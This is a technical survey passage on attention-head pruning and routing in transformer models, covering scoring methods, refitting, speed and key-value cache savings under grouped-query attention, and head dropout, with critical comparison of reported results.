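Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. For attention weights $p_i$, it is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. A head that puts all its weight on one of three tokens has an entropy of 0, and a head that spreads its weight evenly over them has an entropy of 1.10, the maximum for three tokens. Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) argue in *Entropy Meets Importance* that the gradient score doesn't capture this difference, because a focused head and a diffuse one can produce similar outputs. In BERT, they found some low-scoring heads that focused on the words that decided a sentence's sentiment.

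They rescale both measures to run from 0 to 1 and combine them as

$$\alpha\,\hat{I}_h + (1-\alpha)(1-\hat{E}_h)$$

where $\hat{I}_h$ is the gradient score and $\hat{E}_h$ the entropy. Focused heads get a bonus, and $\alpha$ sets its size.

| BERT heads removed | Combined score | Gradient score alone | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86.50 | 86.42 | 85.67 |
| 30% | 85.20 | 84.47 | 79.59 |
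| 50% | 81.43 | 79.50 | 69.82 |

The numbers are averages over eight language tasks, on which the intact model scores 86.80. With 10% of heads removed, the choice of score hardly matters, and even random removal lowers the average only slightly. With 50% removed, the combined score gives an average 1.9 points higher than the gradient score does. More than half of that difference comes from a single task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the results are 68.5 and 59.5. On four of the other seven tasks, the two methods are within 0.3 points.

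Choi and colleagues also tuned $\alpha$ for each task and each level of pruning. An $\alpha$ close to 1 gives nearly the same ranking as the gradient score, so a tuned combination should rarely do much worse than that score, and part of its advantage may come from the tuning. They report relative gains of up to 10.5% on Llama-2-7B, a much larger model.

They also tested entropy by itself, and at 30% and 50% removal it did worse than choosing heads at random. According to their description, this baseline removes the focused heads first, which are the ones the combined score protects. The poor result therefore gives some support for protecting those heads and doesn't show that entropy is useless.

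### Scores from the weights alone

All the methods so far need sample text. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) uses only the model's weights. It computes the length of each row in a layer's query, key and value matrices, and of each column in its output matrix. A head's score is the total amount by which the lengths of its rows and columns exceed a threshold, set at two standard deviations above the mean length for each matrix. If the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the threshold is 1.2, so a row of length 1.5 adds 0.3 to its head's score and a row of length 1.1 adds nothing. In models with grouped-query attention, the query heads in a group split the score of their shared keys and values equally.

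Dewage and colleagues compared this with several scores that need text, on five models. They removed the same share of heads each time and did not retrain. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Score | 12.5% removed | 25% removed | 50% removed |
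|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | Weights only | 18.5 | 27.9 | 152 |
| OPT-6.7B | Gradient | 28.5 | not reported | not reported |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Weights only | 20.4 | 41.4 | 7,227 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Gradient | 11.1 | 17.7 | 47.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Weights only | 22.5 | 121 | 1,072 |
| Mistral-7B | Gradient | 93.6 | 13.3 | 54.1 |

The gradient score was best in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and pruning level, and the weight-only score was best in 5. The weight-only score is surprisingly good for something that takes seconds to compute, but it's not safe to rely on. At 50% pruning, it left LLaMA-3-8B barely able to predict text, with a perplexity of 7,227. Raising the threshold to 2.5 standard deviations reduced that to 283, but the same change more than doubled the perplexity of Mistral-7B.

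The gradient results are erratic too. On Mistral-7B, removing 25% of the heads gave a far lower perplexity than removing 12.5%. Each experiment used a single random seed, so small differences in this comparison mean little. The gradient score here also differs slightly from the 2019 one. It multiplies each weight by its gradient and sums the absolute values over all four of a head's matrices. The slope for $\xi_h$ equals the sum of these products over the output matrix alone, with their signs kept, so positive and negative terms can cancel.

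Perplexity can also fail to reflect damage to particular skills. With half of RoBERTa-large's heads removed, perplexity was 45.8 using the weight-only score and a similar 42.2 using a score that also includes the size of each weight's inputs. But when the model was fine-tuned on a paraphrase task and pruned by the same amount, it still reached an F1 (a 0-to-100 accuracy measure) of 81.4 with the second score, while its F1 collapsed with the weight-only score.

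### Choosing heads that complement each other

Scoring each head separately can't show whether two heads do the same job. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (Livertovsky, Somin and Singer, 2026) groups heads that behave alike and keeps the head with the highest gradient score in each group. To compare behaviour, the method resizes every attention pattern to a fixed grid and measures how differently each head attends to texts from different classes, such as positive and negative reviews.

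The method automatically sets the number of groups at the point where adding more stops helping much. However, the result depends heavily on the degree of the polynomial used to smooth the curve on which that point is found. On BERT-large, degree 2 kept 47% of the heads and degree 6 kept 15%, so the engineer still indirectly decides how many heads to keep by choosing the degree.

With 15% of its heads, the BERT-large pruned by Livertovsky and colleagues scored 53.3% on a five-class sentiment test, compared with 56.8% for the intact model. With the same number of heads, differentiable subset pruning scored 52.2% when it trained the model and the head selection together, and 31.1% when it left the model frozen. The comparison with the frozen model is misleading, because Livertovsky and colleagues retrained their own model for three epochs after pruning and didn't retrain the frozen one. The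 comparison with joint training is much fairer, and there the advantage is only 1.1 points. On MNLI with BERT-large, joint training scored higher at the highest level of pruning, 84.5% to 84.0%.

The two methods reached similar accuracy with very different heads. In one BERT-base run, each method kept 69 of 144 heads, and 36 of these were the same. Two random sets of that size would share 33 on average. When each method kept 26 heads, they shared 11, compared with about 5 expected by chance. This fits the earlier finding that many different subsets of a model's heads are good enough. It also means that a head being kept in a pruning run is weak evidence that it is special.

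Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, calculate overlap directly. They measure how far a layer's output moves, in squared distance, when several parts are missing. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the same number in the output. Removing either one causes a squared error of 1, but removing both causes an error of 2² = 4, twice the sum of the separate errors. If one head adds 1 and the other subtracts 1, removing both causes no error at all. Xu and colleagues store these effects in a matrix $Q$, in which $Q_{ii}$ is the cost of removing head $i$ alone and $Q_{ij}$ the interaction between heads $i$ and $j$. If the set $S$ is already gone, removing head $i$ as well costs

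$$\Delta_i = Q_{ii} + 2\sum_{j \in S} Q_{ij}$$

The program repeatedly removes the head with the lowest $\Delta_i$. After each removal, it updates $\Delta_i$ for every head, as in the three-head example, but it uses additions instead of new passes through the model.

In most layers of LLaMA2-7B, interactions between heads made up more than 60% of the total size of the entries in $Q$. Each layer has 32 heads, so each head has 31 interactions but only one entry of its own. At a 60% share, a typical interaction is therefore about 5% the size of a typical head's own entry. Interactions matter mainly because they add up as more heads are removed. When Xu and colleagues left them out, average accuracy on seven commonsense tests fell from 54.9% to 52.1% with 30% of the model pruned, and from 44.9% to 40.9% with 50% pruned. The intact model scored 61.4%.

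These experiments removed feed-forward neurons along with heads, so the gain can't be credited to head selection alone. How much was pruned from each layer mattered even more than the interactions. When the same share was removed from every layer, accuracy at 50% dropped to 34.0%. The matrix also covers only one layer at a time, so it can't detect when a head in layer 5 backs up a head in layer 3.

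### Refitting the layer after removal

A layer can partly reconstruct a removed head's output if it is correlated with the outputs of the remaining heads. For example, if the removed head always contributed half as much as a remaining head, in the same direction, multiplying the remaining head's output by 1.5 restores the sum exactly. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Exceeding Structural Pruning for Diffusion Transformers without Training*, do this for image generators that use transformer layers to turn random noise into a picture step by step.

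They score each head by the size of its activations multiplied by the size of the output weights that act on them, and remove the lowest. Then they recalculate the output matrix so that the surviving heads come as close as possible to the full layer's original output on sample data. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so it needs no further training:

$$\min_{\hat W,\,\hat\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\hat W z_S + \hat\beta - y\bigr\|^2 + \lambda\,\bigl\|\hat W - W_S\bigr\|^2$$

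Here $z_S$ holds the remaining heads' outputs, $y$ is the layer's original output, and $W_S$ is the part of the original output matrix for those heads. The second term keeps the new weights close to the original ones. The constant $\hat\beta$ makes up for the removed heads' average output.

Zhang and colleagues tested this method on Qwen-Image, which has 24 heads per layer and scores 0.870 on GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their descriptions. With 20 heads per layer, the model scored 0.859 using this method, 0.848 using an existing method based on weights and activations, and 0.812 using weight size alone. With 16 heads per layer, it scored 0.797 using this method, and 0.375 and 0.023 using the other two, respectively.

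The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the choice of heads from the effect of refitting, but a related test suggests that refitting matters more. Pruning feed-forward neurons instead, with the same score, gave a GenEval of 0.81 with refitting and 0.23 without. Ranking the neurons by weight size gave 0.82 with refitting and 0 without. If heads behave similarly, a mediocre choice of heads with good refitting may beat a careful choice with none. Nobody has yet shown this for heads in a language model at the scale of these image generators.

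### Which results can be compared

Each of these papers compares methods on the same model with the same amount removed, but most change more than the choice of heads.

| Comparison | Do both sides get the same retraining? | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: learned selection against gradient score | Yes, both models stay frozen | Little |
| Guo and Sheridan: rescored gradients against entropy | Yes, none | The score and the rescoring change together |
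| Choi and colleagues: combined score against gradient score | Yes, none | Only the combined score has a tuned setting |
| Dewage and colleagues: weights only against gradients | Yes, none | One random seed and some missing results |
| Livertovsky and colleagues: grouped heads against frozen subset pruning | No | Only the grouped model gets retraining |
| Xu and colleagues: with and without interactions | Yes, none | Feed-forward neurons go too |
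| Zhang and colleagues: refitted heads against two scores | Yes, no gradient training | The score and the refitting change together |

Results from different papers are even harder to compare. Guo and Sheridan kept 27 of BERT's heads and lost 6.7 points on financial sentiment without retraining, while Livertovsky and colleagues kept about 28 and lost 2.4 points on MNLI with retraining. Because the tasks and the use of retraining differ, these results are almost no help in judging which method chooses heads better.

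Even the same score can give different results on the same task. Using the gradient score, Michel and colleagues saw no noticeable loss on MNLI until they had removed 40% of BERT's heads, while Choi and colleagues saw accuracy fall by 2.3 points at 30%. Choi and colleagues calculated their combined score from only 32 examples. If they did the same for the gradient baseline, a noisier ranking could explain part of the gap.

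Studies also disagree about which layers matter. Li and colleagues found that their method emptied BERT's last three layers first. When Livertovsky and colleagues ran the joint version of the same method on sentiment data, it kept heads mainly in the last three layers. They attribute this to a bias of gradient-based training towards layers near the output. Since the two teams used different tasks and different versions of BERT, the pattern may reflect the task at least as much as the method. Engineers who copy a list of heads from a paper instead of rerunning the selection on their own model and task may remove the wrong ones.

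## How much time and memory head removal saves

Masking a head saves no time because the chip still computes the head's output. Saving time requires deleting the head's matrices or using a kernel (a small program that runs on the graphics chip) that skips the head before reading its data. The survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same rule to every kind of zero in attention. It recommends that papers report memory traffic and total running time alongside arithmetic operation counts, because a large cut in arithmetic can leave the running time almost unchanged.

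### The ceiling

Deleting heads speeds up only the attention part of a model. Suppose attention takes a share $a$ of the running time and the engineer deletes a share $r$ of the heads. If attention time falls in proportion, the total falls from 1 to $1 - ar$, and throughput, the number of texts processed per second, is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-ar}$$

If attention takes a third of the running time, removing half the heads saves at most a sixth of that time, so throughput rises by at most 20% (1/(1 − 1/6) = 1.2). Removing three quarters of the heads would raise it by at most 33%, and removing all of them by at most 50%.

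The result depends heavily on $a$, attention's share of the running time. This differs from its share of the parameters, which Michel and colleagues put at about a third for their translation model and BERT. Attention's share of the time grows with the length of the text, because each token must be compared with more tokens. It can exceed nine tenths when a model generates text for many users at once, so removing heads can then save much more time.

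### Deleted heads and zeroed heads

Michel and colleagues deleted half of BERT's heads in 2019 and timed the model on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. They ran it on pairs of sentences in batches of different sizes.

| Pairs per batch | Pairs per second, all heads | Pairs per second, half the heads | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 | 17.3 | 1.9% |
| 4 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 2.7% |
| 16 | 114.0 | 134.0 | 17.5% |
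| 64 | 124.7 | 146.6 | 17.5% |

The gain of 17.5% is close to the 20% ceiling and implies, by the formula, that attention took about 30% of the running time. The gain for single pairs is smaller than the variation between runs, so it may be noise.

Small batches probably gain so little because much of their processing time is the fixed time needed to start each operation, and removing heads makes the operations smaller without reducing their number. Going by the throughput figures, the intact model took about 59 milliseconds to process either one pair or four together, so the chip evidently had spare capacity. A batch of 16 took 140 milliseconds, so the amount of arithmetic did matter at that size.

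BERT could lose only about 40% of its heads on this task without noticeable harm, and at that level the formula predicts a gain of around 14%.

Dewage and colleagues measured much smaller savings in 2026, because they set the weights of the removed heads to zero but left the matrices at full size. Zeroing half the heads had effects ranging from a slight increase in running time to a decrease of about 3.5%. They attribute this to the standard attention kernels in the widely used PyTorch library, which process zeroed heads like any others.

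They also report that removing half the heads cuts attention arithmetic by half and the number of parameters by 8% to 16%. The experiment only zeroed the heads, so an engineer would have to delete them to get these savings. Losing half the heads also made the text-generating models much worse at predicting text.

### The cache under grouped-query attention

The lower figure of 8% comes from models with grouped-query attention. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads in each layer (*QK-Wanda*, 2026), so four query heads share each key head and value head. This sharing limits savings in parameters and, much more severely, in the key-value cache.

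*Grouped Value Attention* (2026) gives the number of values in one layer's cache as

$$N = 2\,T\,G\,d_h$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens so far, $G$ the number of key-value heads and $d_h$ the length of one key. The factor 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. The number of query heads doesn't appear in the formula at all. In Llama 3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and keys of length 128, the cache for a text of 8,192 tokens contains about 537 million numbers. At two bytes each, that is about 1.07 gigabytes, whether the model has 32 query heads per layer or 8.

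A group's keys and values are needed until all of its query heads have been removed, and Dewage and colleagues zero the key and value weights only then. The effect of removing 16 of a layer's 32 query heads therefore depends on which 16 are removed.

| Query heads deleted | Attention parameters removed | Cache removed |
|---|---|---|
| Two from each of the 8 groups | 40% | 0% |
| 16 at random | about 41% on average | about 5% on average |
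| All four from 4 groups | 50% | 50% |

The parameter figures come from counting equal-sized blocks. Each layer has 32 query blocks, 32 output blocks, 8 key blocks and 8 value blocks, 80 in all. Deleting 16 query heads removes 16 query blocks and 16 output blocks, or 40% of the total. Emptying four groups removes another 8 blocks. In the random case, the chance that a particular group loses all four query heads is

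$$\frac{16 \times 15 \times 14 \times 13}{32 \times 31 \times 30 \times 29} \approx 0.05$$

so on average fewer than one of the 8 groups disappears. An engineer who wants a smaller cache has to choose whole groups, and may have to give up a useful head because the other three in its group are useless.

Speed follows a similar pattern. A model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, then generates the answer one token at a time. Processing a long prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, so deleting any query head saves time. During generation, the chip spends most of its time fetching weights and cached values from memory. An efficient kernel fetches a group's keys and values once for all four query heads, so deleting two of the four barely reduces how much it fetches.

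Deleting heads can't shrink the cache in models that use multi-head latent attention, such as DeepSeek's. These models store one compressed vector per token, plus a short vector for its position, and derive the keys and values of all heads from them. *Grouped Value Attention* gives the size of this cache as the number of tokens times the combined length of the two vectors, so it doesn't depend on the number of heads.

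### Choosing heads for each input

A head can be idle on one text and active on another, so an alternative to deleting heads is to keep them all in memory and decide for each input which ones to run. This decision has to come before the heads run, because computing all of them and then discarding those with small outputs would save nothing.

A small network called a router decides which heads to run. It takes the token's vector as input and gives each head a score, and the program runs only the heads with the highest scores. *Deja Vu* (2023) added such routers to OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and trained them to predict which heads would produce large outputs. Because the router also takes time to run, the program runs it for the next layer while the chip is computing the current one. This works because a token's vector changes little between layers. From the second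 layer on, the cosine similarity between the vectors of neighbouring layers was about 0.99, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

Skipping half of OPT-175B's heads raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 10.82 to 10.87. The full system generated text 1.8 to 2 times as fast as FasterTransformer, an optimised Nvidia library, when serving one text at a time. Most of that gain came from also skipping feed-forward neurons. Attention accounted for about 30% of the memory traffic, so skipping half the heads alone would have made generation at most about 1.18 times as fast.

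Routers of this kind worked much less well on LLaMA-2-7B, because they predicted poorly which heads the model could do without on a given input. In *Dynamic Activation Pitfalls in LLaMA Models*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024) masked 44% of the heads according to their actual outputs, and the model's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell only from 46.9% to 44.6%. When a two-layer router had to predict which heads to skip, the score fell to 27.5% with 38% of the heads skipped, barely better than guessing among four answers. Skipping just 5% of the heads lowered the score by almost 4 points.

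### Missing cache entries

Skipping heads during generation can also leave gaps in the stored keys and values. Suppose the router skips head 5 for the tenth token and selects it for the eleventh. Head 5 needs the keys and values of all ten earlier tokens, but if the program skipped the head completely, it never computed those of the tenth.

*Deja Vu* solves this by saving the tenth token's input vector. If a later token needs head 5, the program multiplies the saved vector by the head's key and value matrices to get the missing key and value vectors. The extra arithmetic adds little time when the model serves one text at a time, because the chip is mostly waiting for data from memory. But the program does have to fetch the matrices.

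Ma and colleagues tested the effect of wrong cache entries by storing the layer's raw input in place of the skipped heads' keys and values. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, LLaMA-2-7B solved 13.6% with all its heads, 11.4% with some heads masked and a complete cache, and 0.1% with the substitute entries. Substituting only the values gave 1.4%, and only the keys 0.5%.

Ma and colleagues present this as a failure of the method in *Deja Vu*, but they attribute it to matching the queries against vectors that had never been multiplied by the key matrix. If the program multiplies the saved vectors by the right matrices, it gets exactly the keys and values that it skipped, and accuracy should stay at 11.4%. The experiment therefore shows how much a model depends on correct cache entries, but provides little evidence about filling them in later. The choice of test also matters.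 Ma and colleagues switched to GSM8K because most standard tests are multiple-choice and require at most one generated token, so gaps that appear in the cache during generation can't affect accuracy.

### Skipping heads inside the kernel

Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues (2025), in *Polar Sparsity*, avoid the gaps by computing every head's query, key and value for each new token. They save time only in the next step, where a head compares the query with the cached keys and adds up the cached values. For each new token, a layer works as follows:

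1. It computes the queries, keys and values of all heads and adds the keys and values to the cache.
2. A router with a single layer of weights scores the heads, and the program lists the highest-scoring ones for each text in the batch.
3. The attention kernel reads this list and starts work only on the listed heads. It never fetches the cached keys and values of the others.
4. The skipped heads contribute zero to the layer's output.

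The first step wastes a little arithmetic on heads that the kernel then skips. With 1,920 tokens in the cache, a skipped head computes one new key-value pair but avoids fetching about 1,920 old ones. The method saves time but not memory, since all the weights and the whole cache have to stay in memory.

To train the routers, Shrestha and colleagues ran the intact model on 400,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and recorded which heads had the largest outputs. They did not change the model's own weights, and they left all heads running in the first layer, which matters most in a range of models.

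The method is designed for large batches, where skipping neurons saves little. All texts in a batch share the feed-forward weights, so the chip has to fetch a neuron's weights if even one text uses that neuron. If each text used a random 10% of the neurons, a batch of 64 would use about 99.9% of them. Real texts overlap more than that, but the saving still shrinks as the batch grows. Each text has its own cache, however, so skipping a head for one text avoids reading that head's part of the text's cache, whatever heads the other texts use.

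Skipping heads speeds up generation more when the batch is larger, according to a rough count of memory traffic for LLaMA-2-7B. The weights take up about 13.5 gigabytes, and the chip fetches them once per step for the whole batch. Each text of 3,968 tokens adds a cache of 2.1 gigabytes. With one text, the cache makes up 13% of the traffic, and skipping half the heads would make generation about 1.07 times as fast. With 64 texts, the cache makes up 91% of the traffic, and generation would be about 1.83 times as fast.

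The measured speed-ups agree well with this count. Shrestha and colleagues ran the models on A100 chips with batches of up to 512 texts, or as many as would fit in memory. The table gives the highest speed-up for each model and the average accuracy on nine tests.

| Model | Heads active | Tokens per text | Highest speed-up | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 50% | 1,920 | 1.83× | 53.1% | 52.4% |
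| OPT-66B | 30% | 1,920 | 2.2× | 57.0% | 56.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 50% | 3,968 | 1.85× | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 62.5% | 8,192 | 1.51× | 72.4% | 71.2% |

The OPT figures include skipped neurons, so only the LLaMA figures measure the effect of skipping heads alone. OPT-66B ran 1.66 times as fast with a single text, where skipping neurons still works well, and 2.2 times as fast with a batch of 64. The LLaMA models gained little speed with small batches, where the feed-forward layers take most of the time and the router adds more. With 30% of OPT-66B's heads active, the attention kernel alone ran 2.8 times as fast, close to the 3.3 times possible without overhead.

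LLaMA-3.1-70B uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share keys and values. The kernel skips whole groups, because if it skipped only some of a group's query heads, it would still have to fetch the group's keys and values. It keeps 5 of the 8 groups in each layer. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls sooner in this model because the router can skip a group that contains an important head. This matters because most current models share keys and values in this way.

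In their summary, Shrestha and colleagues describe average accuracy as within 1% of the original, but the LLaMA averages fall by 1.2 to 1.4 points. Losses were larger on the harder tests. LLaMA-2-7B fell from 41.8% to 35.6% on MMLU and from 62.8% to 55.2% on RTE, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Guessing scores about 50% on RTE. These results are still far better than the near-guessing scores that Ma and colleagues got from their router on the same model.

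All nine tests are multiple-choice, while the speed-ups apply to generating long texts. Wrongly skipping a head could do more damage over hundreds of generated tokens than in choosing one answer, and small models are known to become unable to solve word problems after losing just a few heads. Without a test such as GSM8K, the accuracy figures are weak evidence that the faster model writes long answers as well as the original.

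The gain also depends on how the model is split across chips. The highest figures come from giving each chip a different set of layers. When Shrestha and colleagues split every layer of OPT-66B across two or four chips, the speed-up reached only 1.8 times at large batch sizes and was smaller at small ones, because each chip already had little work to do.

### Models trained to choose heads

Routers may work better if the model learns to use them during training. In *Mixture of Attention Heads* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022), a router picks a few heads for each token, an idea borrowed from mixture-of-experts models, which pick feed-forward networks the same way. *MoH* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) added heads that run for every token and multiplied each head's output by a weight from the router.

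Jin and colleagues also converted LLaMA3-8B to this design. Using 75% of its heads, it averaged 64.0% on 14 tests, 2.4 points more than the original. The conversion involved 400 billion tokens of further training, which may account for much of that gain. The score on one Chinese-language exam rose from 50.7% to 64.4%, apparently because of the new training data. Their two models trained from scratch give a cleaner comparison. After 200 billion tokens, the larger one averaged 47.9% with all heads, 48.5% with 75% and 47.5% with half, so routing made little difference to accuracy.

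Shrestha and colleagues report that neither design made models faster in practice, because both used ordinary attention kernels that process every head. Other measurements suggest that this claim is too broad.

*SwitchHead* (2023) timed the training of both the 2022 design and its own. Its own design keeps only a few heads but gives each one several alternative value and output matrices, and a router picks among them. Tripathi and Kumar (2026), in *Grouped Query Experts*, applied routing to grouped-query attention. Their model has 8 groups of two query heads, and the router picks one head from each group for each token. One further head always runs, so the model computes 9 heads where the ordinary version computes 16.

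| Design | Operation timed | Speed relative to ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of attention heads, 47 million parameters | Training step | 1.15× |
| Mixture of attention heads, 262 million parameters | Training step | 0.79× |
| *SwitchHead*, 47 million parameters | Training step | 1.38× |
| *SwitchHead*, 262 million parameters | Training step | 1.52× |
| Jin and colleagues, half the heads active | Attention on 512 tokens | 1.59× |
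| Tripathi and Kumar, 9 heads in place of 16 | Reading a prompt of 2,000 tokens | 1.15× |
| Tripathi and Kumar, 9 heads in place of 16 | Reading a prompt of 4,000 tokens or more | 1.67× to 1.80× |

The 2022 design was faster than ordinary attention in the small model and slower in the larger one. *SwitchHead* was faster in both and needed 35% to 39% less memory in training, mainly because it had fewer heads. Its 262-million-parameter model needed as few as 2 to 4 heads, compared with 16 in the ordinary version, so the result is not a direct test of skipping heads.

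The figure from Jin and colleagues is the least useful in practice. They replaced every matrix multiplication, in both the ordinary model and their own, with a version designed for sparse matrices. This isolates the effect of having fewer active heads, but an engineer would compare the new design with the fastest ordinary kernel available, and the gain could disappear in that comparison.

Tripathi and Kumar provide the best evidence that routing can save time, although their model has only 250 million parameters. It averaged 56.0% on three tests, compared with 55.9% for the ordinary version. The speed-up of 1.67 times is surprisingly high. Computing 9 heads instead of 16 could make a model at most 1.78 times as fast, even if it did nothing but attention. By the ceiling formula, a speed-up of 1.67 times is possible only if attention takes over 90% of the running time. That is plausible for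 a prompt of a million tokens, the longest they tested, but harder to believe for one of 4,000. The gain should also be much smaller during generation. Every group stays active and all keys and values stay in the cache, so the chip has to fetch as much from memory as before.

Fu, Wang and Li (2026), in *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention*, make the missing cache entries part of the design. When a token skips a head, that head never stores the token's key and value, so later tokens that use the head can't attend to the skipped token there. The model learns to work with these gaps because they are present throughout training.

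In their example, each token uses 8 of 32 heads, so the cache is a quarter of the usual size. If the router spreads tokens evenly, each head stores a quarter of the text. A new token reads from only 8 heads, so it fetches a quarter of a quarter, or one sixteenth, of what it would fetch from 32 ordinary heads. Compared with an ordinary 8-head model, the cache is the same size and a new token fetches a quarter as much.

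Fu and colleagues trained models with 0.6 to 1.2 billion parameters and report that the design can be more accurate than ordinary models with the same total number of parameters. One risk is that a token will need information from an earlier token that went to different heads. The method also requires training a new model, so it can't make an existing one more efficient.

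## Switching off random heads during training

Head dropout switches off random heads during training and restores them all at inference. It therefore saves no time, unlike a router, which switches some heads off during both training and inference. Head dropout is meant to make the finished model more accurate by keeping it from depending on a few heads while the others learn little. Four groups published versions of the method in 2020, two for translation and two for speech recognition.

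### One training step

In DropHead, the version by Zhou and colleagues, each attention layer goes through the same steps for every batch of training text:

1. The program draws a mask $\xi_h$ for each head, which is 0 with probability $p$ (the drop rate) and 1 otherwise.
2. It multiplies each head's output by its mask.
3. It divides the sum of the outputs by the fraction of heads kept.
4. It computes the loss and updates the weights. A masked head gets no gradient, so only the other heads learn from that batch.

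At inference the program skips the first three steps and runs every head. As a formula, the layer computes in training

$$\text{MHA}(x) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\xi_h\,\text{Att}_h(x), \qquad \xi_h \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1-p), \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\xi_h$$

The DropHead paper calls $p$ the dropout rate but draws the masks from Bernoulli($p$), which gives a 1, and so keeps a head, with probability $p$. The rate of 0.2 in its translation experiments would then keep only a fifth of the heads. The paper also lowers $p$ to 0 at one point in training, which would switch off every head, so Zhou and colleagues must have meant Bernoulli($1-p$).

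Dividing by $\gamma$ fails if the program masks every head in a layer, because $\gamma$ is then 0. This practically never happens with 16 heads and a drop rate of 0.2, but with 4 heads and a rate of 0.5, which one of the speech systems uses, it happens in one layer out of 16, so the program needs a special rule for it. *Stochastic Attention Head Removal* (Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem with the ordinary dropout rule, which multiplies each remaining head by $1/(1-p)$. If every head in a layer is masked, the residual connection carries the input past the attention. The drawback is that the size of the sum then depends on how many heads remain.

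Both rules keep the average of the attention sum the same in training and at inference, but normalisation in the next block can then make the averages differ. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) shows this for ordinary dropout. Suppose the next block receives the vector (1, 1) at inference, and dropout in training turns the first number into 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its average is still 1. If the block then divides each vector by its length, the first number becomes 0.71 at inference but 0 or 0.89 in training, for an average of 0.45. Head dropout acts at the same point in the network, so it should cause a similar mismatch.

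### Why random masking should spread the work

Suppose a layer has two heads that contribute $a$ and $b$ to a sum that should equal 1, and the loss is $(a+b-1)^2$. Without dropout, $a = 1, b = 0$ and $a = b = 0.5$ both give zero loss. Head dropout sometimes removes one head and doubles the other's contribution, so the loss on those batches is $(2a-1)^2$ or $(2b-1)^2$. Only $a = b = 0.5$ now gives zero loss in every case. With $a = 1, b = 0$, the loss is 1 whenever either head is removed.

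Switching off random heads during training is one way to prevent co-adaptation, in which parts of a network become useful only in combination with particular others. Because any of the other heads may be switched off, each head has to be useful without relying on particular ones. Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes more heads learn something useful and reduces overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training data that don't hold for new text.

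### DropHead in translation

Zhou and colleagues trained the larger of the two original Transformer designs to translate English into German, on 4.5 million sentence pairs. They also trained a variant with twice as many heads, each half as large, so the number of parameters stayed the same. The table gives BLEU scores, each the median of five runs.

| Training method | 16 heads per layer | 32 heads per layer |
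|---|---|---|
| No dropout on attention | 28.7 | 28.4 |
| Ordinary attention dropout | 28.7 | 28.5 |
| Head dropout at a constant rate | 29.2 | 29.3 |
| Head dropout with a varying rate | 29.4 | 29.6 |

The paper claims a gain of 0.9 BLEU "without any other modification in the model architecture". That figure matches the difference between the best 32-head model (29.6) and the 16-head baseline (28.7), so it does include a change of architecture. Between models with the same number of heads, the gain is 0.7 with 16 heads and 1.2 with 32. The larger gain is partly due to a weaker baseline, since doubling the heads without head dropout lowered the score by 0.3 BLEU.

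Zhou and colleagues also lowered the ordinary dropout in the feed-forward layers from 0.3 to 0.2 in the models with head dropout, but not in the baseline, because that worked better on development data. The comparison doesn't show how much of the 0.7 difference comes from this change.

Scheduled head dropout helped most when applied only to the encoder-decoder heads, raising the score from 28.6 to 29.1 in a separate comparison. Applying it only to the encoder's heads gave 28.9, and only to the decoder's self-attention heads 28.7. Removing encoder-decoder heads after training also harms translation models the most.

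### The V-shaped schedule

The varying rate follows a V. It falls linearly from $p$ to 0 during warm-up, the opening phase of training in which the size of the weight updates gradually increases, then rises linearly back to $p$ by the end of training. Zhou and colleagues intend the high rate at the start to stop a few heads from becoming dominant, which they say happens very early, and the high rate at the end to limit overfitting. The low rate in between lets the model fit the data.

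They also tested each side of the V on its own, stretched over all of training. A rate that only rises scored 29.0, and one that only falls scored 28.7, the same as no head dropout. The constant rate scored 29.2 and the V 29.4. All three varying schedules have the same average rate, half the maximum, so the amount of dropout can't explain the differences between them.

The falling schedule casts doubt on the first of the two reasons, because a high rate early on should have helped by itself if preventing early dominance were the main benefit. Also, in the model that Michel and colleagues pruned during training, all heads still seemed to matter about equally after two epochs. Zhou and colleagues generally follow the original Transformer recipe, in which warm-up is a small fraction of training, so the V-shaped schedule may reach its lowest rate before any head has become dominant. The V-shaped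 schedule scored best, but it beat a constant rate by only 0.2 BLEU.

### BERT and pruning

Gains were smaller for BERT. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it on seven text classification datasets, and scheduled head dropout raised accuracy on all of them, by 0.4 points on average. Only the largest gain, from 94.6% to 95.5% on film reviews, was significant at the 5% level. They also trained a smaller transformer from scratch on the same datasets, and head dropout raised its accuracy by 0.8 points on average. In their summary, they give the gain as "around 1.0", which is closer to the smaller model's average than to BERT's.

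Their explanation is that BERT's dominant heads had already formed during pretraining, which used no head dropout. BERT also had less room to improve, because its accuracy was already over 97% on three of the seven datasets. Pretraining a model with head dropout would separate the two explanations, but Zhou and colleagues left that for later work.

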